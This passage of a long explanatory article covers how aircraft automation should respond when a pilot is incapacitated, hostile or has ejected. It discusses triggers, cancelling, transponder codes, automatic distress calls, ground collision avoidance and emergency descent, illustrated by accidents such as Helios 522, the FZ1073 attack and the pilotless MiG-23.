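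The first response should therefore do little harm if it is wrong, and the pilot should be able to stop it with one press. A question on the screen meets both conditions in almost any situation. Levelling the wings is harmless at 20,000 feet but may be dangerous in a valley or seconds before touchdown, so the designer has to check the response separately for each phase of flight. A descent may take the aircraft through other traffic. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, notes that manufacturers are increasingly fitting ordinary crewed aircraft with technology that can change the flight path without crew input. Controllers will have to deal with false activations of this technology as well as real ones.

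### Cancelling and handing back control

Anyone who can reach the right button can cancel Garmin's emergency autoland, for example by pressing the autopilot button on the panel or the red disconnect button on the control wheel. The screen then shows how to restart the system, in case a passenger switched it off by accident. This is sensible because a mistaken cancellation can be fatal.

Pilots' organisations want cancelling to stay this easy. *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), calls for pilots to be able to override or disengage such systems instantly, take over full control and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. This is plainly right for a capable pilot, but an aircraft that cannot detect whether its pilot is capable has to give the same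 power to one who is still confused.

A single press of the disconnect button doesn't show whether the pilot is fit to fly. A pilot who wakes at 12,000 feet after several minutes without enough oxygen may feel well, press the button and fly badly. The designer could require proof of recovery first, such as typing in the present altitude, but this would be a mistake near the ground, where a healthy pilot cancelling a false activation has no time to do it.

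It is safer to return control at once and check the pilot afterwards. The system can stay armed and repeat its prompt after one minute instead of ten. It can request the altitude then, when a wrong answer does little harm, and keep warning the pilot if the cabin pressure is still low. How the pilot flies is the best evidence of recovery. A recovered pilot will hold a steady course or make purposeful turns, whereas a confused one may let the bank steepen until the protection system intervenes again. A healthy pilot will occasionally fail one of these checks, so a single failure should trigger another prompt, and the system should take over again only after several failures in a row.

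### When a human is too slow

These precautions only work if there is time to ask. In a hovering F-35B there may not be, so the jet can eject its pilot automatically. It balances on a fan at the front and an engine nozzle at the back, and losing either one tips it over. A broken drive shaft to the lift fan can turn the jet nose down in less than two seconds. According to The War Zone, two Soviet jets with separate lift engines, the Yak-38 and the Yak-141, had automatic ejection for apparently the same reason. The Harrier, an older jet that also hovers, has no automatic ejection. Its thrust comes from four nozzles close to its centre of gravity, so if the engine falters the aircraft sinks more or less level and the pilot has usually had time to get out.

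The function responds only to the aircraft's condition, so it can fire the seat when the pilot is fully alert but too slow to react. It also breaks the rule that a first response should do little harm when wrong, since a false ejection would probably destroy the jet and could injure the pilot. It can still be justified under the inequality above, because the benefit B is the life of a pilot who would otherwise almost certainly die. Designers can also make the misfire rate f very small by arming the function only in the hover and firing the seat only after a movement that no pilot would command. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they did so, because the exact conditions that fire the seat are not public.

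### The hostile pilot on flydubai FZ1073

A hostile pilot defeats nearly all of these triggers. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, published the latest official findings on flight FZ1073 and the alleged plot against Ben Gurion Airport in *UAE Attorney-General announces updates on investigation into the flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (9 October 2026). According to these findings, the 29-year-old co-pilot had used two earlier flights to Tel Aviv to learn the route. He held a pilot's licence and had passed the airline's checks, none of which revealed his views or plans.

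When the co-pilot attacked the captain, a pilot travelling on board to fly the return leg noticed the cockpit door opening and closing oddly and used the access code to get in. With a cabin crew member and several passengers, he rescued the captain and restrained the attacker. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

These are a prosecutor's findings and rest partly on a confession. The Attorney-General announced them before the review of recordings and technical reports was finished, and in late November Indian investigators were still waiting for documents from the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA seeks UAE documents, permission to question individuals in Flydubai hijacking attempt*. Accounts also differ on how the rescuers got in. Singh (2026), in *Flydubai cockpit attack*, quotes Israel's prime minister as saying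 the wounded captain opened the door.

The dive left very little time. Payne and Plucinska (2026), in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*, report that the aircraft fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, while Singh gives nearly 14,000 feet in slightly less time. At either rate, an aircraft at 33,000 feet would reach sea level in just over a minute.

Most triggers would not have activated. The cabin apparently kept its pressure, as an analyst interviewed in Khaleej Times' *'Missing' oxygen masks, landing with a damaged rudder* (2026) saw no evidence of a pressure fault, which would explain why the oxygen masks did not drop. The co-pilot was conscious and could have answered any prompt, and an eye sensor would have found him awake. The dive could have triggered a system that monitors the flight path, but a pilot can switch off the ones described above.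 Ynet's *flydubai attacker may have shut down engines during 16,000-foot plunge, report says* (2026) repeats an Italian newspaper's claim that he disconnected the autopilot before the dive, though the official findings do not mention this. The rescue began because a colleague became suspicious about a door.

### Automation that a pilot cannot switch off

The case for taking control away from a hostile pilot starts with the reinforced cockpit door, which can keep out rescuers as well as hijackers. Regulators made these doors compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and on many aircraft an attacker inside the cockpit can block the door code. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and flew into the Alps, killing 150 people. Investigators also blamed the pilot for a Mozambique Airlines crash that killed 33 people in 2013, when the other pilot seems to have been locked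 out. Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist quoted by Enikos, says pilot suicides have killed more people on commercial aircraft since 2001 than terrorism has. The passengers on FZ1073 depended on an alert pilot who happened to be near the cockpit.

Boeing's 2006 patent proposed an alternative system that, as Mint describes it, would detect a security breach, cut the pilots off from the controls and pass the flight to a qualified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Nobody has put it into service.

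False activation is a much bigger problem with hostile pilots than with incapacitated ones. If hostile pilots are a hundred times rarer, appearing once in 100 million flight hours, a trigger that misfires once in 100,000 hours would lock out a thousand innocent crews for every attacker. Letting the pilot cancel the activation solves most of the problem for incapacitation, but an attacker would cancel it too.

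The crew's authority matters for the same reason. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew failed to overcome it. Without a way to switch the software off, they would have had even less chance. IFALPA represents pilots and has an interest in their authority, but these crashes are good evidence for its position.

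A ground link would also create a new target. Someone who broke into it might threaten every aircraft fitted with it, rather than the single aircraft that an attacker with an axe threatens. Somebody would also have to be in charge of the link. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, an opinion article, points out that the technology for a ground override is almost two decades old, and argues that one reason no commercial aircraft has used it is that no regulator has been willing to decide who would control it.

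Narrower designs avoid some of these difficulties. The F-16 fighter has a system that overrides the pilot to prevent a collision with the ground, regardless of what the pilot intends. But an airliner's crew must sometimes land in a field or a river, which such a system might prevent, and a hostile pilot who cannot dive could still shut down the engines.

Another possibility is a lockout that has no link to the ground and can only land the aircraft at a suitable airport. A hijacker who triggered it could only cause a landing, and no one would hold a key to it. This is the most promising version, but airliners are not ready for it. Their current automatic landing systems need specially trained crews and precise ground signals, which few runways have. A lockout would also have shut out the two pilots who saved FZ1073. If it had engaged only after the dive, it would have had to land an aircraft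 missing a large piece of its rudder.

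## Tell others through automatic distress calls and position reports

Once a trigger has started the default behaviour, people outside the aircraft need to know. Controllers have to move other traffic out of its way, an airport may have to clear a runway, and rescuers need its position if the flight ends in a crash. The aircraft can send a transponder code, a spoken radio message, position reports by satellite or a crash beacon signal.

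### Transponder codes

A transponder's reply to radar carries a four-digit code, which appears beside the aircraft on the controller's screen. Four codes signal trouble.

| Code | Meaning | Which aircraft without a pilot in control it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 7700 | Emergency | One whose pilot has ejected or become incapacitated |
| 7600 | Radio failure | None, because it implies that a pilot is still flying |
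| 7500 | Hijacking or other unlawful interference | One with a hostile pilot, if anybody is able to set the code |
| 7400 | Lost link | A remotely piloted aircraft |

The lost-link code became an international (ICAO) standard only on 26 November 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026). The United States had used it since 2016 and Britain since May 2026. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* explains why the older codes fit badly. A controller could take 7600 to mean that a pilot can still see and steer, and 7700 to mean a danger to life, which a drone following its programmed route may not pose. Older equipment will take time to switch. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) warned controllers that some unmanned aircraft would go on sending 7600.

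A controller can learn the type of problem from a transponder code, but not the aircraft's flight path. The FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* tells American controllers who see 7400, the lost-link code, to look up the lost-link procedure in that aircraft's operating approval and make room for the aircraft to follow it. In Britain, operators brief controllers on the path before the flight. Under the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), controllers treat an aircraft showing 7400 as unknown if it flies a different path.

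No transponder code means "the pilot is unconscious" or "nobody is aboard". In December 2025, SOLO, a European research project on incapacitated crews, received a proposal for a dedicated incapacitation code. Such a code would inform controllers faster than a sentence, but international adoption could take years, since 7400 took ten years to go from an American rule to an international one. For now, a crewed aircraft should send 7700 and explain the situation in words.

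### What the spoken message contains

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, lists what an emergency autoland system may transmit and gives a sample transmission that names airports near Kansas City.

| Item | Sample wording | What a controller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | "N123B" | Find the aircraft on the screen |
| What has happened | "pilot incapacitation" | Declare an emergency and expect no answers |
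| Position | "12 miles southwest of KOJC" | Check that the right aircraft is on the screen |
| Chosen airport | "landing KIXD airport" | Warn the tower and send for an ambulance |
| Runway | "runway 36" | Clear it, because the system does not check for closures or vehicles |
| Time to landing | "in 13 minutes" | Decide when to stop other take-offs and landings |

Garmin's system sends this message on the frequency in use and on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. It also sets the transponder to 7700. Unless high ground or an obstacle is near, the aircraft then flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning towards the airport.

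The 25-second pause before the first turn is short. At 250 knots, the aircraft covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time. The FAA's sample message is about 31 words long with each letter and digit read aloud, and takes about 19 seconds at 100 words a minute. If the message and the pause begin together, the controller has six seconds between the end of the message and the first turn, enough to look at the screen and perhaps warn one other pilot.

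When Garmin's system starts by itself, it waits two minutes before taking control so that the pilot can cancel. A designer could give controllers more time by having the aircraft transmit a brief warning of a possible emergency at the start of that wait. Controllers would then hear about more false activations, so they should only have to pay attention until the two minutes are up.

SOLO has tried much longer pauses. In its trials, the aircraft kept to an initial segment for seven minutes if the crew became incapacitated in cruise, and for three minutes if the aircraft was already in the busy airspace around its destination. At 450 knots, an aircraft flies about 52 nautical miles in seven minutes. A long pause gives controllers plenty of time to act, but a pilot having a stroke reaches hospital later. No single length of pause suits both an empty sky and the approach to a large airport, and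 SOLO's advisers have discussed varying it by phase of flight.

Controllers may also miss the aircraft's radio messages. The planned European system would wait for a gap between other calls, send its first messages on the frequency in use and then move to the emergency frequency, which many controllers are not required, or even able, to monitor. The aircraft will not respond if a controller asks it to repeat a message, because SOLO has not considered such a function. Its managers rely on the aircraft repeating the message several times within a few minutes. Repetition is a reasonable substitute for speech recognition if some of the repeats are sent on the frequency the controller is using.

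### What the controllers' federation wants

IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the federation's April conference in Bucharest, supports these systems because they are likely to save lives, but objects that each manufacturer designs its own. When cabin pressure fails and the crew do not react, some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees to the left as they descend, while an Airbus A350 following its planned route moves about three nautical miles to the right of it. Controllers need to know which maneuver to expect because the aircraft will not take instructions.

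Under the paper's draft policy, controllers should have risk-based procedures and contingency plans, along with proper training and guidance. The systems should follow the ICAO procedures that already apply to aircraft flown by pilots, so that they behave the same way in every region. Elsewhere the paper calls for the appropriate transponder code, standard phrases on specified frequencies, and English at ICAO's Level 4, the working standard for international flying. It adds that controllers should not be held accountable when an unstandardised system brings two aircraft too close together.

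The third demand is the most useful to a designer and the hardest to meet. IFATCA points out that existing emergency procedures rely heavily on a pilot's judgement, and they also differ by region. In Europe, a pilot should turn off the route before an emergency descent. Over the North Atlantic, the pilot should descend midway between two of the parallel tracks. An engineer can program either manoeuvre and a map of where each applies, but not an instruction to "use common sense". Until ICAO writes a standard, the designer has to choose one manoeuvre for each region and publish it.

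Some evidence suggests that a predictable message works. In SOLO's simulations, controllers gained a good shared understanding of the emergency from the automatic calls. However, they were expecting an emergency, and the simulations were unrealistically smooth.

### Position reports and crash beacons

Radio calls and transponders only work if somebody is in range. ICAO reviewed aircraft tracking after Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, and the review led to a rule on distress tracking. According to ICAO's *ADS Guidance*, the rule covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kilograms that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024. This includes new aircraft of old types but not airliners that were already in service. Since 1 January 2025, aircraft covered by the rule must, when in distress, automatically transmit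 information that fixes their position at least once a minute.

Coverage is still patchy. Some manufacturers could not get their equipment certified in time, and ICAO noted that several states were granting exemptions. According to the FAA's December 2024 notice, *Global Aeronautical Distress Safety System (GADSS)*, about 88 countries had reported meeting the rule. The FAA does not require distress tracking within the United States.

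The reports go to a shared online repository, which alerts the airline, air traffic control and the rescue services. In *Global aircraft emergency signals now reach rescue services directly* (November 2025), ICAO announced that the repository had begun receiving data from aircraft worldwide. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *COSPAS-SARSAT Emergency Locator Transmitter Distress Tracking Emergency Phase Status* (2025), the repository sends each responsible party only one email, though rescue centres also receive the beacon alerts through their own system.

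A designer should connect the distress beacon to whatever trigger starts the default behaviour, so that reports begin while the aircraft is still flying steadily. Beacons that meet ICAO's rule start transmitting in flight when the aircraft takes up an unusual attitude, flies at an unusual speed or is in danger of hitting the ground, among other conditions. An airliner cruising on autopilot with two unconscious pilots shows none of these signs, and Helios Flight 522 flew like that for much of its last journey. The crew can also start the beacon by hand, but not if they are unconscious.

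Older crash beacons start on impact and send a signal to satellites. *Cospas-Sarsat documents updates for ELT-DTs* (St-Pierre, 2017), a presentation from the secretariat of the satellite rescue programme, describes the beacons' reliability after a crash as a long-standing problem, especially on large aircraft, which usually hit the ground at high speed. In 2010, the programme began studying beacons that start before impact. A crash beacon is still worth carrying as a backup, but a plan for an empty aircraft should not depend on one.

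### How the F-35B disappeared

The F-35B that lost its pilot near Charleston in 2023 sent none of these signals. The electrical fault had disabled its transponder 41 seconds before the ejection, so controllers saw only a primary target, a radar echo with no identity or height. The tower thought the pilot, callsign Swede 11, was breaking off his approach, and radioed climb instructions to the empty cockpit. At about 13:40, some four minutes before the jet crashed, the pilot telephoned from the ground to report that he had ejected.

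By then, Charleston had already lost the jet's radar echo, at 13:38:26 and about 24 nautical miles from the airfield. The U.S. Marine Corps investigation attributes the loss to the failed transponder, the jet's stealthy shape and its eventual descent below radar coverage. The lack of a transponder code also made it hard for controllers to pass the track from one radar centre to the next.

The search area shifted as radar data arrived. The search began around Lake Moultrie, near Charleston's last contact, extended to Lake Marion, and had moved north to the border of two other counties by 20:00. At 22:35, nearly nine hours after the crash, the operations centre received an air defence unit's last contact. Two hours later it received another from the civilian centre at Jacksonville. The two positions were 32 nautical miles apart. The next day, an analysis of the radar data pointed towards the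 town of Hemingway, where one resident had heard a thump and another had seen a flash.

A position report limits the area that has to be searched. If an aircraft crashed t minutes after its last report, it is somewhere in a circle of area πr² around the reported position, where r is its speed multiplied by t. The table uses 550 knots, the approximate speed at which the F-35B hit the ground.

| What searchers know | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) |
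|---|---|---|
| The jet crashed within 64 nautical miles of the base | 64 | 12,900 |
| Its position 5 minutes 41 seconds before the crash, when Charleston lost it | 52 | 8,500 |
| Its position one minute before the crash | 9.2 | 260 |

The last report cuts the area by a factor of nearly 50. A search aircraft flying at 120 knots, whose crew can see half a nautical mile to each side, covers 120 square nautical miles an hour. It would need more than four days of continuous flying to search the largest circle and a little over two hours to search the smallest. Because the area grows with the square of the interval, a report every two minutes would leave four times as much ground to search as a report every minute. If the report also includes the direction of flight, and the jet could not have strayed more than 30 degrees to either side of it, the 260 square nautical miles shrink to 44.

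The real searchers had some radar contacts, so they never had to cover the whole circle in the first row. But they learned the figure of 64 nautical miles only when they found the wreck, and a jet with fuel left might have flown much farther. The wreckage also lay in small pieces under dense trees and was hardly visible from the air, so even with an exact position, they would have had to do some of the search on foot.

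A satellite position reporter wired to the same circuits as the transponder might have failed with it, so the equipment needs its own battery, aerial and satellite navigation receiver. On this flight, the ejection signal would also have had to start it, because a jet in a gentle climbing turn does not look like an aircraft in distress.

### When a military aircraft should stay silent

A combat aircraft has reasons to transmit nothing. Any radio signal can reveal a stealthy jet's position, and an enemy who hears a distress call may reach the pilot or the wreck and its secrets before rescuers do. Even in peacetime, aircraft in American airspace may switch off the equipment that continually broadcasts their position if the FAA's security office gives permission, and controllers may not tell them that the equipment seems to be broken.

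These reasons hardly applied over South Carolina, where the jet was on a training flight under civilian air traffic control and had its transponder on until the fault. Its silence mainly hid it from people trying to help and from other aircraft's collision-warning systems, which rely on transponders. It also left the secrets in the wreck unguarded for more than a day.

The aircraft should have two settings, and somebody should have to choose between them before take-off. In the peacetime setting, an ejection would switch the transponder to 7700, start a spoken message in plain English and send the aircraft's position to the civilian rescue system every minute. In the wartime setting, the aircraft would stay off civilian frequencies and either send its position only to its own side, in short encrypted bursts, or not send it at all. Since most flights are for training, the peacetime setting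 should apply unless the mission plan changes it. An aircraft returning from combat could switch back to the peacetime setting after crossing a boundary in the plan, provided that its navigation still works.

The F-35 erases its secure communications when the pilot ejects, and in the wartime setting an aircraft that has erased its codes cannot send an encrypted position. The designer can have the aircraft send one last report before the erasure, which delays the erasure by a moment, or give the distress transmitter its own code that would be of little use to an enemy. Peacetime messages need no secret codes, so the erasure does not affect them.

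It is not clear from the published findings whether an ejection also sets an F-35's transponder to emergency, but it would have made no difference that afternoon because the transponder was not working. For any other aircraft, a reviewer should look up in the flight manual what an ejection does to the transponder and to the codes, then check both effects on the ground by simulating the seat's signal.

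### Messages that claim too much

The FAA's sample message states "pilot incapacitation" as a fact, but the system detects only that somebody pressed a button, that the cabin pressure fell or that nobody touched the controls. In December 2025, it reported an incapacitated pilot aboard a King Air whose crew were well. A controller who believes such a message may stop calling a pilot who could answer, and may send an ambulance when the crew need something else.

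More careful wording does not lower the aircraft's priority, because American controllers must treat a system-generated distress message as a declaration of emergency, whatever the stated reason. The message can therefore report the evidence without offering a diagnosis.

| What started the system | Wording that states what it knows |
|---|---|
| Button | "Emergency button pressed. Pilot condition unknown." |
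| Low cabin pressure | "Cabin pressure low. No pilot response." |
| No answer to a prompt | "No pilot response for three minutes." |
| Ejection from a single-seat jet | "Pilot has ejected. Aircraft is empty." |

Only the ejection message is definite. "No pilot response" is one word longer than "pilot incapacitation", so it barely lengthens the call.

The aircraft also has to withdraw a distress call that no longer applies. In September 2024 something struck a Cirrus Vision Jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and its emergency autoland came on twice, for ten seconds each time, before the pilot landed normally. Any call that began in those ten seconds would have been out of date before it ended. When a pilot cancels autoland, the system should announce this on the same frequencies ("Autoland cancelled, pilot flying"), or a controller may keep clearing a runway for an aircraft that is no longer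 heading there. The system should keep sending 7700 until the pilot or a controller has chosen another code.

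## Hold course while the pilot may recover, or until the fuel runs out

### The case for keeping the aircraft flying

After sending its distress call, the aircraft can carry on as before. If an autopilot is already holding height and heading, this needs no new equipment and gives an unconscious pilot time to wake up. The aircraft can still land or ditch later. A false activation does no harm, because the aircraft keeps doing what it was already doing.

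The value of that time depends on why the pilot passed out. Fighter pilots can faint in a hard turn, when the acceleration draws blood away from the brain, and they usually come round soon after the turn eases. A pilot short of oxygen needs thicker air first. The FAA's *Socata TMB 700*, a set of lessons from a 2014 accident, describes two cases in which pilots woke because their aircraft had lost height. In 2007 both pilots of a King Air passed out because they had switched off the oxygen supply to their masks, and came round after the aircraft had fallen below 8,000 feet. In 2016 the pilot of a small Cessna jet lost consciousness at 43,000 feet, woke at 7,000 and landed. Both aircraft had been falling out of control, and the strain of the fall and recovery damaged them badly.

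In the 2014 accident, a TBM 900, a single-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure with a pilot and his wife aboard. The pilot stopped answering controllers after descending to 25,000 feet. About half an hour later, fighter pilots saw that both were unconscious but breathing heavily. The autopilot held course at 25,000 feet until the fuel ran out and the aircraft fell into the Caribbean. The couple might have woken if the autopilot had instead descended to thicker air while there was still fuel.

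### Pulling up before the ground

Holding course does not help if the course leads into the ground. The F-16 and F-35 fighters have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, for this case. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain ahead. When the predicted path meets the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear. The pilot then regains control, and can also override the manoeuvre, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

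A jet diving at angle γ and speed V, and pulling n times the force of gravity, loses a height of roughly

V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

before it levels out. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull uses about 1,500 feet. Each second spent rolling upright first uses nearly 600 more. Doubling the speed quadruples the height needed for the pull, so a fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and would interrupt ordinary low flying. Waiting until the last moment also reduces false activations, because a capable pilot will normally have pulled up by then.

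The system has saved several unconscious pilots. In May 2016 a trainee in Arizona passed out as he began a hard turn, without the narrowing vision that usually warned him. He woke to hear his instructor calling "recover" and saw the ground approaching fast, but the jet had already started its recovery. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports two cases from 2020. One pilot lost consciousness at 15,800 feet, and the system took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. The other passed out at 17,000 feet, and it took over at about 4,000. Both woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they could not have avoided hitting the ground on their own.

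Lockheed Martin, which makes the jets, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. That total may include conscious pilots, because the system also protects those who are disoriented or distracted. The US Air Force Research Laboratory reports that ground collisions have caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, so the benefit is large even if the count is slightly too high. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) announced that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system on F-16s.

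Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and stored terrain data, so it may not be available after a serious electrical fault. It also can't keep the jet from running out of fuel. A pilot who faints in a turn will probably be awake after one automatic pull-up, but a designer still has to specify what the jet does if the pilot remains unconscious.

### Descending to breathable air

Emergency descent mode is designed for a loss of cabin pressure. According to Aviation Week's *Auto Emergency Descents*, it is standard on newer jets that cruise at high altitude, and research has found that 80 per cent of pilots who have never experienced a sudden loss of pressure take up to 15 seconds to respond correctly, which is nearly all the time they have to act at 40,000 feet.

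Albright (2017), in *Emergency Descent*, reproduces the sequence from the flight manual of the Gulfstream G450, a business jet he used to fly:

1. The mode is armed above 40,000 feet with the autopilot on, and a low cabin pressure warning starts it.
2. The autopilot turns the jet 90 degrees to the left, and the automatic throttle reduces the engines to idle.
3. The jet descends to 15,000 feet at its maximum operating speed.
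4. It levels off, and the throttle restores enough power to hold 250 knots.

The pilot can stop the descent by disconnecting the autopilot. Albright advises against this, because the autopilot will level the jet even if the pilot passes out on the way down.

He also found that the jet's manuals are inconsistent about whether the mode is armed at 40,000 feet or only above it. A completeness check should find this kind of gap, and a jet can easily cruise at exactly that height. The threshold itself is a bigger weakness, because the mode would not start at 39,000 feet, where a pilot has less than a minute of useful consciousness. Newer Gulfstreams have a threshold of about 30,000 feet, as does the system in Honeywell Aerospace's *Automatic Descent Mode ADM Your Ticket to Operational Safety*.

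Small unpressurised aircraft need a different trigger because they have no cabin pressure to lose. Cirrus Design's *Hypoxia Detection and Automatic Descent* (2014), a manual supplement for the single-engined SR22, describes an optional system that works above 14,900 feet with the autopilot on. If the pilot touches no key or knob for a period that depends on altitude and the time of useful consciousness there, the screen shows "ARE YOU ALERT?" Two stronger warnings follow at one-minute intervals. A minute after the last, the aircraft descends to 14,000 feet, stays there for four minutes, and then descends to 12,500. It does not turn, so it may descend through traffic on the same route.

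Pilots may be unable to recover at these heights. The FAA warns that people are noticeably impaired at 15,000 feet, and the pilots in its two recovery cases woke at about half that height. It advises pilots who suspect a lack of oxygen to go below 10,000 feet, terrain permitting, but mountains often make that unsafe. Mont Blanc is about 15,770 feet high, so even a descent to 15,000 feet would be dangerous near its summit. A fixed height is therefore a poor compromise. An aircraft with terrain data like that used by Auto GCAS could descend to the lowest safe height for its location, then go lower once past the mountains.

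An unnecessary descent is harmless only where terrain and traffic allow it. The King Air whose Autoland system took control from a capable crew in December 2025 had lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). Colorado's highest peak is about 14,440 feet, so a descent to the usual 15,000 feet would clear it by less than 600 feet.

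### When nobody recovers

Three investigations show what can happen when an aircraft keeps flying. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2023) covers a chartered Learjet, and its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a private Cessna Citation. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by the Greek accident investigators (AAIASB), covers Helios Flight 522.

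| Flight | Height held | From last radio contact to crash | What interceptors saw | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learjet 35, 1999 | About 46,400 feet when first intercepted | 3 h 46 min | Windscreens covered with ice or condensation, and no movement | Open field near Aberdeen, South Dakota |
| Helios 522, Boeing 737, 2005 | 34,000 feet | 2 h 43 min | Captain's seat empty, someone slumped in the co-pilot's, passengers motionless in oxygen masks | Hills 33 km north-west of Athens airport |
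| Citation 560, 2023 | 34,000 feet | 1 h 58 min | One person slumped in the cockpit, no masks hanging in the cabin | Mountain forest near Montebello, Virginia |

All 131 people aboard the three aircraft died. Nobody on the ground did.

Controllers had cleared the Learjet to 39,000 feet, but it climbed past its operating limit of 45,000. In the last half hour of the cockpit recording, the cabin pressure warning sounds continuously, followed by an engine winding down, a stall warning and the autopilot disconnecting. The jet then spiralled into the ground within about two minutes. It had had more than three and a half hours to make an emergency descent. According to the fuller account in NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief*, such a descent from 45,000 to 15,000 feet takes this type of aircraft about 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

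Helios 522 had a complete route programmed into its flight computer and followed it precisely. It crossed the KEA radio beacon, began what looked like a standard approach to Athens and passed over the airport still at 34,000 feet, because nobody had set the autopilot to descend. It then flew the procedure for an abandoned landing, returned to the beacon and circled there for 72 minutes.

More than two and a half hours into the flight, an F-16 pilot saw a person without an oxygen mask enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel about a minute later. The cockpit recorder picked up two weak distress calls, and the person eventually responded to the F-16 with a hand movement, but the second engine stopped at about 7,000 feet. Holding course had kept the aircraft flying long enough for someone to reach the controls, but it left that person with almost no fuel.

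The Citation reached its destination on Long Island still at 34,000 feet. It then turned south-west, flew almost straight for another 50 minutes and ended up about 600 kilometres away. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had probably been flying the aircraft until it could no longer keep control. The NTSB did not establish that the Citation had run out of fuel, as the Learjet and the Helios flight had.

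In all three cases, the pilots had probably lost consciousness during the climb, so every minute at cruising height made recovery less likely. Accident reports leave out pilots who faint briefly, wake and carry on, so these flights cannot show how often holding course works. But they show that it works badly after a loss of pressure unless the aircraft also descends.

### The MiG-23 that flew to Belgium

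On 4 July 1989 a Soviet colonel, Nikolai Skurigin, took off in a MiG-23 fighter from Bagicz, near Kołobrzeg on the Polish coast. Placha Hetman's *Mikojan and Guriewicz MiG-23 from Bagicz*, which spells his name Skudrin, gives the flight recorder's data for the first minute. The engine lost speed 29 seconds after the jet left the runway, and the colonel ejected ten seconds later, at about 150 metres. He later reported that he had steered the jet towards the sea, but the recorder's data contradict this. Placha Hetman attributes the engine trouble to electrical connectors corroded by salt water.

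The engine recovered within seconds of the ejection, faltered for another 18 seconds and recovered again. The National Interest's *How a Russian MiG-23 Ended Up Crashing Inside a Belgian Farmhouse* (2019), which draws on a book by Davies and Dildy, explains that losing the weight of the pilot and seat moved the centre of gravity back and raised the nose. The jet began to climb at the speed it was trimmed for. Placha Hetman adds that its stabilisation system worked flawlessly. The jet eventually reached about 12,300 metres (40,000 feet).

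The empty jet flew west only because the colonel had taken off in that direction from the runway at Bagicz, which runs roughly east and west. If he had taken off to the east, it would probably have headed for the Soviet Union. It crossed East Germany and entered West German airspace at 9:42, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilotless MIG Flies Into NATO Skies, Crashes* (1989). The Soviet Union gave no warning, and the Belgian foreign minister complained about this, according to a New York Times report that a user copied into the forum thread *1989 MiG crash in the city of Kortrijk (Belgium)*.

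Two American F-15s took off from Soesterberg in the Netherlands. At first their pilots could hardly understand their instructions, because several ground stations were trying to direct them at once and blocking each other's calls. When one pilot flew alongside the MiG, he saw that it had no canopy, seat or pilot. According to his wingman, he had to repeat this 15 to 20 times before the controllers believed him.

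Accounts of what the F-15s were allowed to do differ:

- In the Los Angeles Times report, a NATO spokesman explained that officials had hoped to wait until the MiG was above the North Sea and have the F-15s bring it down there without risk to people on land. A second official added privately that they had decided against attacking over land because nobody could predict where the wreckage would fall.
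- The wingman, Captain Bill Murphy, recalled that permission to fire came after the MiG had run out of fuel, and only if the pilots believed that firing would cause less damage on the ground than letting it crash.
- Placha Hetman writes that the American pilots received no order to shoot, while French fighters had orders to do so if the MiG entered France.
- Sandboxx's *The USAF once intercepted a pilotless MiG over Europe* has the pilots receiving approval to shoot over the North Sea and choosing to let the jet fall into the English Channel.

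The newspaper report is the best evidence of what headquarters wanted, because it came from officials within a day. Murphy gives the best account of what the pilots heard, though it depends on his memory. The two accounts are compatible if the instructions changed when the fuel ran out. Placha Hetman may also be right, since conditional permission is not an order. Sandboxx's version fits least well, because Murphy describes a jet gliding towards the French city of Lille.

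As the aircraft descended through about 15,000 feet, the two Americans agreed to fire if it looked likely to reach Lille. They judged that it would crash before then, in thinly populated country, and made their weapons safe. It hit a house near Kortrijk in Belgium, wings level as if landing, and killed an 18-year-old man, though Murphy thought it had come down in an empty field.

The New York Times put the pilotless flight at about 560 miles, or 900 kilometres. Placha Hetman gives nearly 1,100 kilometres, but the straight-line distance is about 920. By his account, the jet took off at 9:14 and ran out of fuel a little under 70 minutes later. Belgian officials put the crash at 10:37. If both are right, the jet glided for about 13 minutes. The Learjet hit the ground about two minutes after its engine wound down. A designer who plans for an aircraft to hold course until the fuel runs out therefore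 does not know how far it will glide or where it will come down.

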